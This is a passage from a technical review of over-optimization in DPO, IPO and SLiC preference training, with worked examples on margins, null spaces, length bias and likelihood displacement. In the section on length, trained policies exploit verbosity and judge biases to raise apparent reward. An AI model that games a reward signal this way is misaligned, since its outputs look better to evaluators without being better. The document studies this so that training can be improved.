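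Rafailov and colleagues compared the classification accuracy and loss of their checkpoints with their win rates. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO checkpoints of the same size, accuracy did not predict which would write better summaries. Loss did not predict win rates any better than accuracy did.

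A small calculation shows how accuracy can miss drift completely. Take any scoring function $s(x,y)$ and consider the policies

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,s(x,y)}, \qquad k>0$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta k\,s(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 therefore does not change which of two responses to a prompt has the higher reward, so accuracy stays the same. But the policy concentrates on the responses that score highest under $s$, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises.

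The loss does respond to $k$, but its minimum need not be anywhere near the peak in quality. Suppose the implicit reward ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has the same absolute size $t$. The held-out loss is then

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-t}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{t})$$

This loss is lowest at $t=\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The corresponding gap between log-ratios is 8.5 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 85 nats at $\beta=0.01$. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would therefore allow a gap ten times as large at $\beta=0.01$, regardless of response quality.

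In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that held-out loss did not indicate that response quality was falling. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of conversations with an assistant, and GPT-4 judged 500 of the model's responses at each stage. They also tracked ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This differs from implicit-reward accuracy, which first compares each probability with the reference model's.

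Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of DPO that varied the reference model's influence on the loss. The two measures tracked each other more closely when that influence was stronger.

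Ranking accuracy is also a poor target because DPO changes few rankings. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margins of pairs already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, this threshold is 0.13, far below the starting loss of 0.69.

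Rafailov and colleagues suggest why a good fit to the data can coexist with bad responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one can read its preference for each next token as an estimate of the reward that will follow. Write $q(t)$ for the estimate attached to token $t$. The value of the current position is then

$$V = \beta\log\sum_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\,e^{q(t)/\beta}$$

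The sum includes tokens that never occur at this position in the data. Suppose two tokens are possible and equally likely under the reference model, with estimates of 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, while $V$ is 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V$ approaches the highest estimate, so a single token whose estimate is too high can raise the value of everything that leads up to it. This is consistent with the greater over-optimization at small $\beta$, but the researchers did not measure the token estimates to confirm it.

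*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates 16 DPO configurations on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One configuration's score on the banking tasks collapsed to 0.01. The best guide for choosing a checkpoint was whether the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed positive, meaning that the policy made them more likely than the reference model did. Margin and accuracy were less useful. This rule would have failed on TL;DR, where win rates at first improved while chosen responses were becoming less likely. The dependable check is to sample responses from the policy during training and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them.

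### Length as an exploited feature

Response length is one feature that a drifting policy exploits. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured it on TL;DR and the HH dialogues in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Chosen responses are slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 37.9 tokens versus 35.2 on TL;DR (8% longer) and 79.6 versus 75.7 on HH (5% longer). After DPO, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

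Park and colleagues then tested whether response length explained the implicit reward. Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward on the dataset's own responses, but 30% to 46% on responses sampled from the trained policy. They conclude that the policy exploits an error that appears only outside the training data, much as an RLHF policy exploits its reward model.

But part of this contrast follows from the definition of the implicit reward. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. When the policy generates the tokens, each contributes a KL divergence on average, which is never negative. If the average is 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a log-ratio of about 5 and a 100-token answer about 10, even if training has taught the policy nothing about length. Stored responses were not generated by the policy, so their log-ratios need not grow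 with length. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the regression is.

To counter it, Park and colleagues subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, the margin $m$ in the loss becomes

$$m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs in which the longer response was preferred therefore influence training less, and pairs in which the shorter one was preferred influence it more.

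Length regularization made answers much shorter without a statistically significant effect on win rates at the same $\beta$. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if $\beta$ is large, but this lowers quality. At the same answer length, length-regularized runs with a small $\beta$ had win rates almost 20% higher on HH and almost 15% higher on TL;DR than ordinary runs at $\beta=0.5$. The length-regularized runs had also drifted further from the reference, so length is not simply another measure of drift.

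In one pair of runs, length also seemed to cause the early peak. On HH with $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. For the rest of the two epochs, only length and KL divergence increased. The length-regularized run improved steadily throughout and finished with a higher win rate, less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long.

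Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak is partly due to the judge, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They cite earlier work in which win rates judged by GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a response. Such a bias would exaggerate the early gains, when answers suddenly get longer. It would also tend to hide a later decline if answers kept growing, so it is unlikely to have caused the decline after the peak.

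When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same length regularization to Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR over a range of KL budgets, quality still rose and then fell. The regularized models did better after a correction for length, but over part of the range they had lower win rates than ordinary DPO, and over-optimization may even have become worse. The most likely explanation for the difference from the HH run is that the regularized HH policy had not drifted far enough for its quality to decline.

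A regression across model sizes also suggests that length is only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of sampled summaries on their length. Length explained more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first. If so, length matters most early in training, before most of the decline. But the regression measures only the share of variation that length explains. Total variation probably grows with drift, so the absolute effect of length could still be growing.

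*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) refines the remedy by changing how the loss computes a response's likelihood, to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences. It reports better results with outputs 10 to 40% shorter. But to use a length penalty, developers must know in advance that length is the feature to penalize. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help against other kinds of exploitation.

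### Other models, data and judges

The main experiments used one task, one judge and a family of models that was already dated by 2024. In their one check outside that setting, Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the HH dialogues with DPO and SLiC, and again found over-optimization as KL divergence grew. They did not test IPO there.

A year later, a group with no authors in common repeated the TL;DR experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model from Meta, for two epochs with three random seeds. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse as KL divergence rose. DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss and length-regularized DPO did the same. Of the existing methods they tested, only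 $\chi$PO, which uses a stronger penalty on drift, avoided the decline.

This replication also addresses a weakness of the original design. In the 2024 experiments, people labelled the pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, so a falling win rate could mean that the summaries were improving by people's standards while getting worse by GPT-4's. Nguyen and colleagues used a single gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the summaries. The win rate still fell, so quality can rise and then fall even without disagreement between labellers and judge. However, the gold model is itself a trained network, and its scores may be less reliable for unusual summaries.

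The judge can still decide which method looks better. On the HH dialogues, Nguyen and colleagues had both a trained reward model and GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Length-regularized DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% |

Length regularization slightly improved results when the reward model was the judge, but lowered them by 13 percentage points when GPT-4 was. Claims that one loss over-optimizes less than another therefore need to be tested with more than one judge.

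In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on TL;DR for four epochs and report that DPO is less robust to over-optimization than their own loss. They and Nguyen and colleagues were each promoting an alternative to DPO, so both groups had a reason to choose settings where DPO does badly, such as a very small $\beta$ or many epochs. Their results are better evidence that the decline occurs than that it is typical of well-tuned training.

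Math problems can be graded against known answers instead of by a judge. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) compares three DPO runs on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The run with $\beta=0.001$ reached the highest accuracy, about 80.9%, and then collapsed. The runs with $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$ were more stable but peaked lower. Because the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$, the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold each time they cut $\beta$ tenfold, to keep the first steps similar in size. The collapse could therefore come from the high learning rate as well as the small $\beta$, but not from a judge's preferences.

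## Two small examples: an unbounded margin and responses absent from the data

When a prompt has only two or three possible responses, we can write out every policy and minimize the DPO loss by hand. These examples leave out most of a language model's complexity, but they show two weaknesses in the loss. If all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss also doesn't limit how much probability the policy gives to responses absent from the preference data.

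### A pair whose labels all agree

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and every label ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. The DPO loss on this pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls toward zero as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. The loss approaches zero only as the probability of $y_2$ does, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided and has no effect on the optimum when they are completely one-sided.

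Real preferences are rarely that one-sided, but datasets often are, because they usually contain one label per pair. In an example from Azar and colleagues, people prefer $y_1$ 80% of the time. With many labels, the best margin $m$ is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. The log-ratio gap, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, equals $m/\beta$. The best gap is then 1.4 nats at $\beta=1$ and 14 nats at $\beta=0.1$, so $\beta$ controls drift as intended. With a single label, however, one response wins 100% of the comparisons, and one time in five it is the less preferred one. Even three independent labels would all agree 52% of the time.

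Azar and colleagues tested the argument on three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with one label for each pair: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. The policy was a table of three adjustable numbers, one per response. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on $a$ at every $\beta$ they tried.

They also argue that DPO gives zero probability to any response that appears in the data but never wins, which must happen often when there are many responses and few labels. This follows from the loss, since making such a response less likely improves every margin it enters. The dataset printed for their demonstration is probably a misprint, because it contains only two opposite labels on $a$ and $b$, and the reference policy already minimizes the DPO loss on those.

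### What β still controls

At any given margin, $\beta$ sets the size of the log-ratio gap:

| Margin | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Gap at $\beta=0.1$ | Gap at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 nats | 100 nats |
| 2 | 88.1% | 20 nats | 200 nats |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50 nats | 500 nats |

A gap of 50 nats means that training has multiplied the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about $5\times10^{21}$. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 5 nats is enough to make the policy pick the better one 99.3% of the time. DPO predicts the same 99.3% preference only when the gap reaches 50 nats, because it multiplies the log-ratios by 0.1 before comparing them with the labels.

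Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the coefficient $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate optimum but cannot change where the optimum is. In the two-response example, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 increases the log-ratio gap $h$ by $2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ at each step. Reaching a margin of $\beta h = 5$ therefore takes about $76/\beta^2$ steps, which is 7,600 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and 760,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

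This seems to predict that a smaller $\beta$ causes less drift in a short run, the opposite of what happened on TL;DR. The optimizer probably explains the difference. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so largely cancels the constant factor $\beta$. Runs with different $\beta$ therefore start at a similar speed, but at a smaller $\beta$ the pairs keep their weight until the gap is much wider.

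### Why a separate reward model behaves differently

RLHF has the same problem in principle. If all labels prefer $y_1$, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy under that reward never produces $y_2$. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularize reward models, so the fitted rewards stay finite.

A small penalty on the size of the rewards gives the reward model's loss a minimum at a finite reward difference. If $\Delta$ is that difference, the loss $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+0.05\,\Delta^2$ is smallest at $\Delta\approx1.63$. The RLHF optimum for this reward has a log-ratio gap of $1.63/\beta$, or 16 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.6 nats at $\beta=1$. Training the policy for longer only brings it closer to that gap, because the reward model is now fixed. In DPO, the same parameters define both the reward and the policy, so further training keeps raising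 the reward difference.

Azar and colleagues therefore describe underfitting the reward model as crucial to RLHF's stability and mention stopping DPO early as a partial substitute. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that finite rewards do not prevent over-optimization in general.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the infinite margin to a choice that RLHF and DPO share. Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximizing reward is the same as maximizing the average log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can offset them.

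IPO maximizes the probability of winning instead, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty always matters. Return to the two responses, and let each response face an opponent drawn at random from the two, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. Then $y_1$ wins 75% of the time and $y_2$ wins 25%. These win rates act as rewards, so the optimal log-ratio gap is

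$$\frac{0.75-0.25}{\tau} = \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

Starting from a uniform reference, IPO's optimal policy picks $y_1$ 51% of the time at $\tau=10$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$. DPO's optimal policy would pick it 100% of the time in all three cases. Azar and colleagues reach the IPO optimum without reinforcement learning by minimizing the squared difference between each pair's log-ratio gap and $1/(2\tau)$.

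This $\tau$ equals half the $\beta$ in the form $g(m)=(m-1)^2$, where the target gap is $1/\beta$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the target as $\beta/2$, so in their notation a larger $\beta$ permits more drift.

IPO's target gap is finite but can still be large. At $\beta=0.01$, it is 100 nats, and IPO keeps pushing a pair apart until the gap reaches that value. IPO drifted less than DPO on TL;DR at the same $\beta$, as its design suggests, but it uses the same target for every pair, however strong or weak the preference.

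Fisch and colleagues show that with this uniform target, adding a label that prefers one response to another can shrink the gap between them. Suppose the data contain only two labels, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, and let $T$ be the target gap. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which separates $a$ from $c$ by $2T$. If we add a label preferring $a$ to $c$, that pair also has a target of $T$, and the best compromise separates $a$ from $c$ by only $4T/3$.

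Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object that both DPO and IPO move the policy even where the reference is already ideal. The log-ratio gap is zero when the policy equals the reference, and for almost any set of labels, some other gap gives a lower loss. If people prefer $y_1$ 80% of the time and the reference already produces it 80% of the time, DPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ produces it 94% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any such loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is ideal.

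They use "ideal policy" to mean one that reflects human preferences in proportion. RLHF is not designed to produce such a policy either. Its objective also favours 94% over 80% in this example, because the gain in reward exceeds the penalty for drift. The objection therefore applies to reward maximization as well as to DPO's method of achieving it.

### A third response that no pair contains

IPO controls the gap between the two responses in a pair, but the pair may hold very little of the total probability. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues add a response $y_3$ that the reference can produce but the data never include. Every policy with the right ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$ then minimizes the IPO loss. At $\tau=0.5$ that ratio is 2.7, so the loss is minimized whether the probabilities of $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ are (0.49, 0.18, 0.33) or (0.0027, 0.0010, 0.9963). IPO has a unique optimum only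 if every response can appear in the data. Azar and colleagues assume this in their main theorem, as do Chen, He and colleagues in theirs.

Rafailov and colleagues give a similar example for DPO. The reference is uniform over three responses, and the dataset has two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. The labels balance, so the loss is lowest when the margin is zero. That happens whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal probability, however small:

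| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.69 | 0 nats |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.69 | 1.08 nats |

Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimum. The margin is undefined there because it contains the logarithm of 0/0, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to that point without changing the loss.

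The drift in the table is small only because the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of one third. If that probability were one in a million, a policy that almost always produced $y_3$ would still be at the minimum of the loss, but it would be nearly 13.8 nats from the reference. The response $y_3$ could be anything, including a string of nonsense.

A separate reward model is also trained without data on $y_3$, but it assigns $y_3$ a definite score, which developers can influence through regularization. If the penalty on rewards pulls all three scores to zero, the RLHF optimum is exactly the reference policy.

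### The query matrix and its null space

Rafailov and colleagues generalize this example with some linear algebra. Make a table with one column for every possible response and one row for every preference pair. In each row, write $+1$ under the chosen response, $-1$ under the rejected one and $0$ everywhere else. This is the query matrix $Q$. For the three responses and two contradictory labels, it is

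$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $v$ lists the log-ratios of all responses. The product $Qv$ contains the log-ratio gap of each pair, and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses depend on the policy only through these gaps.

The null space of $Q$ is the set of changes to $v$ that leave every gap unchanged. Here it contains $(1,1,0)$, which shifts $y_1$ and $y_2$ together, and $(0,0,1)$, which shifts $y_3$ alone. Start from the uniform reference and subtract 5 from the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their probabilities each fall from 0.333 to 0.0022. For the probabilities to sum to one, $y_3$ must rise to 0.9955, which adds 1.09 to its log-ratio. Both changes lie in the null space, so none of the three losses changes.

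For a language model, the null space is enormous. The query matrix for TL;DR has about 92,000 rows, but it needs a column for every possible summary of each post. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each post has about $10^{141}$ possible summaries of 30 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the DPO loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on responses outside the data, provided that the null space of $Q$ includes some change to the responses in the data. This condition always holds, although they suggest conflicting labels as a way to meet it. Every row of $Q$ sums to zero, so lowering the log-ratios of all the compared responses by the same amount never changes a gap between them. Conflicting labels matter because they give the loss a finite minimum.

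### Which minimum training reaches

A loss can have bad minima that training never reaches. In the three-response example with a single label preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, suppose that each response has its own adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability). Gradient descent then raises the logit of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. Once the first two logits have each moved by 5, $y_1$ has a probability of 99.3% and $y_3$ has fallen to 0.7%. The policy has become far too confident, but it has moved towards the chosen response. With contradictory labels, the gradient at the reference is zero, so the policy stays there.

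In a neural network, the same parameters determine the probabilities of many responses. Rafailov and colleagues studied the effect in a toy problem small enough to compute every probability. The policy makes three successive choices, each among three actions, like a language model writing three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The possible sequences form a tree with 27 paths. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weights at every step.

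They first fine-tuned the network on three demonstrated sequences, then trained it on one preference pair in which one demonstrated sequence was preferred to another. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC at $\beta=0.01$, $0.1$ and $0.5$.

All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the pair, and most of that share went to a few sequences. The sequences in the pair, including the chosen one, could lose much of their probability. The trends were similar across the values of $\beta$. IPO's finite target and SLiC's flat region did not prevent the shift, as expected from the null-space argument.

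The results varied a lot from run to run. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept a large share of the probability, and three repetitions gave noisy curves that differed from each other. This variation is consistent with many equally good minima, since the random details of training then determine which one the policy approaches. But the example is deliberately extreme, with one preference pair among 27 sequences and a network trained repeatedly on that pair.

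### Chosen responses with almost no probability

Fisch and colleagues combine the unbounded margin with the missing response. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then reaches the lower limit of the DPO loss exactly when the probability of every rejected response approaches zero and every chosen response has some positive probability, however small.

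Suppose the reference policy is uniform over three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the data contain one label preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\beta=0.1$. A sensible policy that assigns them probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has a log-ratio gap of 1.8 nats and a loss of 0.61. Another policy assigns $y_1$ probability $10^{-9}$, $y_2$ probability $10^{-30}$, and $y_3$ the rest. Its gap is 48 nats and its loss is only 0.008, even though it almost never produces the preferred response.

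This result again concerns where the minima lie, and gradient descent on separate logits would not reach them. Fisch and colleagues therefore follow gradient descent in a simple model with shared parameters, a bag-of-words policy in which each token has one logit that applies at every position. When two responses have the same length, training on the pair changes each token's logit in proportion to the difference between its counts in the two responses.

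Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "good", "bad", "short" and "summary", the chosen response is "a good short summary", and the rejected one is "a bad short summary". The responses differ in one word, so training raises the logit of "good" by some amount $s$ and lowers that of "bad" by $s$. The other logits don't move. Starting from equal token probabilities, the responses change as follows:

| $s$ | Log-ratio gap | "a good short summary" | "good good good good" |
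|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 nats | 0.22% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 4 nats | 0.06% | 24% |
| 5 | 10 nats | 0.00003% | 92% |

The chosen response's probability rises slightly at first and then collapses, as probability shifts to a response that repeats the distinguishing word. At $\beta=0.1$, the last row corresponds to a margin of only 1, so a pair would still have more than half of its initial weight. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, which is compatible with the small initial rise.

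They also find that the collapse is fastest when the two responses are nearly the same. This makes early stopping a compromise, because training may cause collapse on similar pairs before it has much effect on very different ones. Real language models account for word order and context and would not simply repeat "good", but DPO can also lower the probability they give to chosen responses.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

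As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. They fit a reward model $r$ to the preferences, then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in $r$. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose order no longer matters, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^2$$

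Reward model distillation gives each pair a finite target that depends on the strength of the preference. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 0.5 between the reward model's scores for the two responses gives a target gap of 5 nats, and a difference of 3 gives 30 nats. The pairs need no labels at this stage, so developers could add as many as they like.

Distillation alone does not remove the null space, because its loss also depends only on differences within pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that it reaches the RLHF optimum if the training pairs cover all possible responses, a condition the three-response example does not meet. Some of their methods therefore add a penalty on the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$.

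In that example, the forward KL divergence is zero at the uniform reference, 3.5 nats at (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) and infinite at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding it as a penalty leaves the reference as the only minimum. The penalty also makes DPO's best margin finite when all labels agree. In an approximate analysis, a penalty with weight $\gamma$ gives a best margin of $\log(\beta/\gamma-1)$, or 4.6 at $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.001$. But forward KL only weakly discourages the policy from putting probability on a single strange response, because it averages over the reference's responses and not the policy's.

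Their main experiment tested resistance to biased labels. They trained a reward model on TL;DR, used it as an oracle to relabel the pairs, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. When the longer summary was preferred at most half of the time, all methods with distillation got significantly higher oracle rewards than DPO and IPO. The best method in this range combined the forward KL penalty with distillation from five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with only the forward KL penalty added did no better than distillation.

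On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an artificial bias, distillation's gains over DPO were small. Against the fine-tuned starting model, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons, single-model distillation 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2%, with the rest tied. Distillation seems useful when the labels have a known bias that reward models can offset. Because Fisch and colleagues chose $\beta$ and checkpoints on validation data, the experiment provides little evidence on whether distillation would stop the decline in a DPO run that continues too long.

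### From small tables to one epoch of training

Fisch and colleagues expect DPO to degenerate on typical preference datasets unless developers regularize it further, because a model with billions of parameters can fit every label. They assume that training reaches the optimum, but the decline on TL;DR began before the model had seen any pair twice.

During the first epoch, each batch is a fresh sample of labelled pairs, so memorizing old labels does not lower the loss on the next batch, but learning to predict how people judge pairs of a given kind does. If 80% of the labels on similar pairs agree, the best margin for those pairs is 1.39, even though each pair has only one label. The infinite margin that results from a single label per pair is therefore mainly a risk over many epochs. In the first epoch, it can arise only for comparisons on which people would practically always agree.

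The effect of $\beta$ in real training also differs from what the tabular argument implies. Near the degenerate optimum, drift should be extreme at every $\beta$, but in the TL;DR runs it varied clearly with $\beta$. Finite margins are enough to explain this, because the log-ratio gap at a given margin is inversely proportional to $\beta$.

The null-space argument fits the first epoch better. New batches bring new pairs, but nearly all possible responses remain absent from the data, and the loss does not depend on their total probability. This applies equally to DPO, IPO and SLiC, and all three over-optimized on TL;DR, although IPO did so less. Because responses share parameters, training can move probability to unseen responses from the first update onwards, without repeating any pairs.

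Quality does not necessarily fall as a result. Some unseen responses are better than any in the data, and a policy has to produce new responses to improve. Rafailov and colleagues therefore expect a little of this extrapolation to help and too much to do harm. The query matrix also represents the responses as unrelated, whereas a network that learns to prefer accurate summaries will usually make other accurate summaries more likely. The null space means that the loss does not constrain this generalization, so whether it helps depends on the network and the data.

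## Preferred responses that become less likely during training

In the small examples, a policy could lower the DPO loss while making the chosen response less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. The same thing happens in real language models. Training lowers the loss, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than it started. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

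The probability lost by the chosen response has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it was something the model would say, and had it answer with a single token. After brief supervised fine-tuning on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token, at $\beta=0.1$. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of tokens.

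| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | variants of "yes" |
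| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

The model treats variants of a word that differ only in capitalization or a leading space as separate tokens. Increases in the probability of these variants are harmless. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The paper's appendix makes these results look less alarming. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 40 percentage points on average within five steps. By step 25, the token "no" with a space in front had gained 90 points, and "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers. The table also lists the largest fall between any two steps, so a fall can follow an earlier rise. In at least four of the six cases, the chosen token was still more likely after 100 steps than before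 DPO. Gemma-2B's "No", for example, gained 84 points overall. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, though in this case it did so only briefly.

To explain why preferred responses can become less likely, Razin and colleagues look at how a model computes token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so any component the two unembeddings share cancels out.

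Suppose the answers start at 90% "No", 5% "Never" and 5% "Yes", and their unembeddings differ only along one direction, which encodes how negative an answer is. "No" has the value 2, "Never" 3 and "Yes" −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so DPO moves the hidden embedding towards less negative answers:

| Shift of the hidden embedding | Growth of the log-ratio gap | No | Never | Yes |
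|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 nats | 69% | 2% | 28% |
| −1 | 1 nat | 25% | 0.5% | 75% |

The loss improves with every step because the probability of "Never" falls even more than that of "No". Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the probability of "No" up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, training on a single preference pair cannot make a one-token preferred response less likely.

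Real unembeddings have many dimensions, and the difference between two of them need not point away from the chosen token as it does here. In all six cases, most of the difference was at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along "No" had length 0.16 and the part at right angles had length 3.14. Training therefore pushed the hidden embedding almost entirely at right angles to the unembedding of "No".

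### Which pairs cause displacement

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues traced displacement, the fall in a preferred response's likelihood during training, to pairs of responses that differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a math problem that are identical except for one wrong digit.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ in only one digit, the tokens before that digit cancel out of the loss, but the shared tokens after it do not, because they follow different text. Suppose the next token has a probability of 90% after the correct digit and 60% after the wrong one, and the network treats the two contexts so similarly that any change to the token's logit applies to both. Raising that logit by a small amount $\delta$ adds about $0.1\delta$ to the log-probability of the chosen response and $0.4\delta$ to that of the rejected one. Training therefore lowers the logit to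 widen the gap between the responses, which makes the correct solution less likely.

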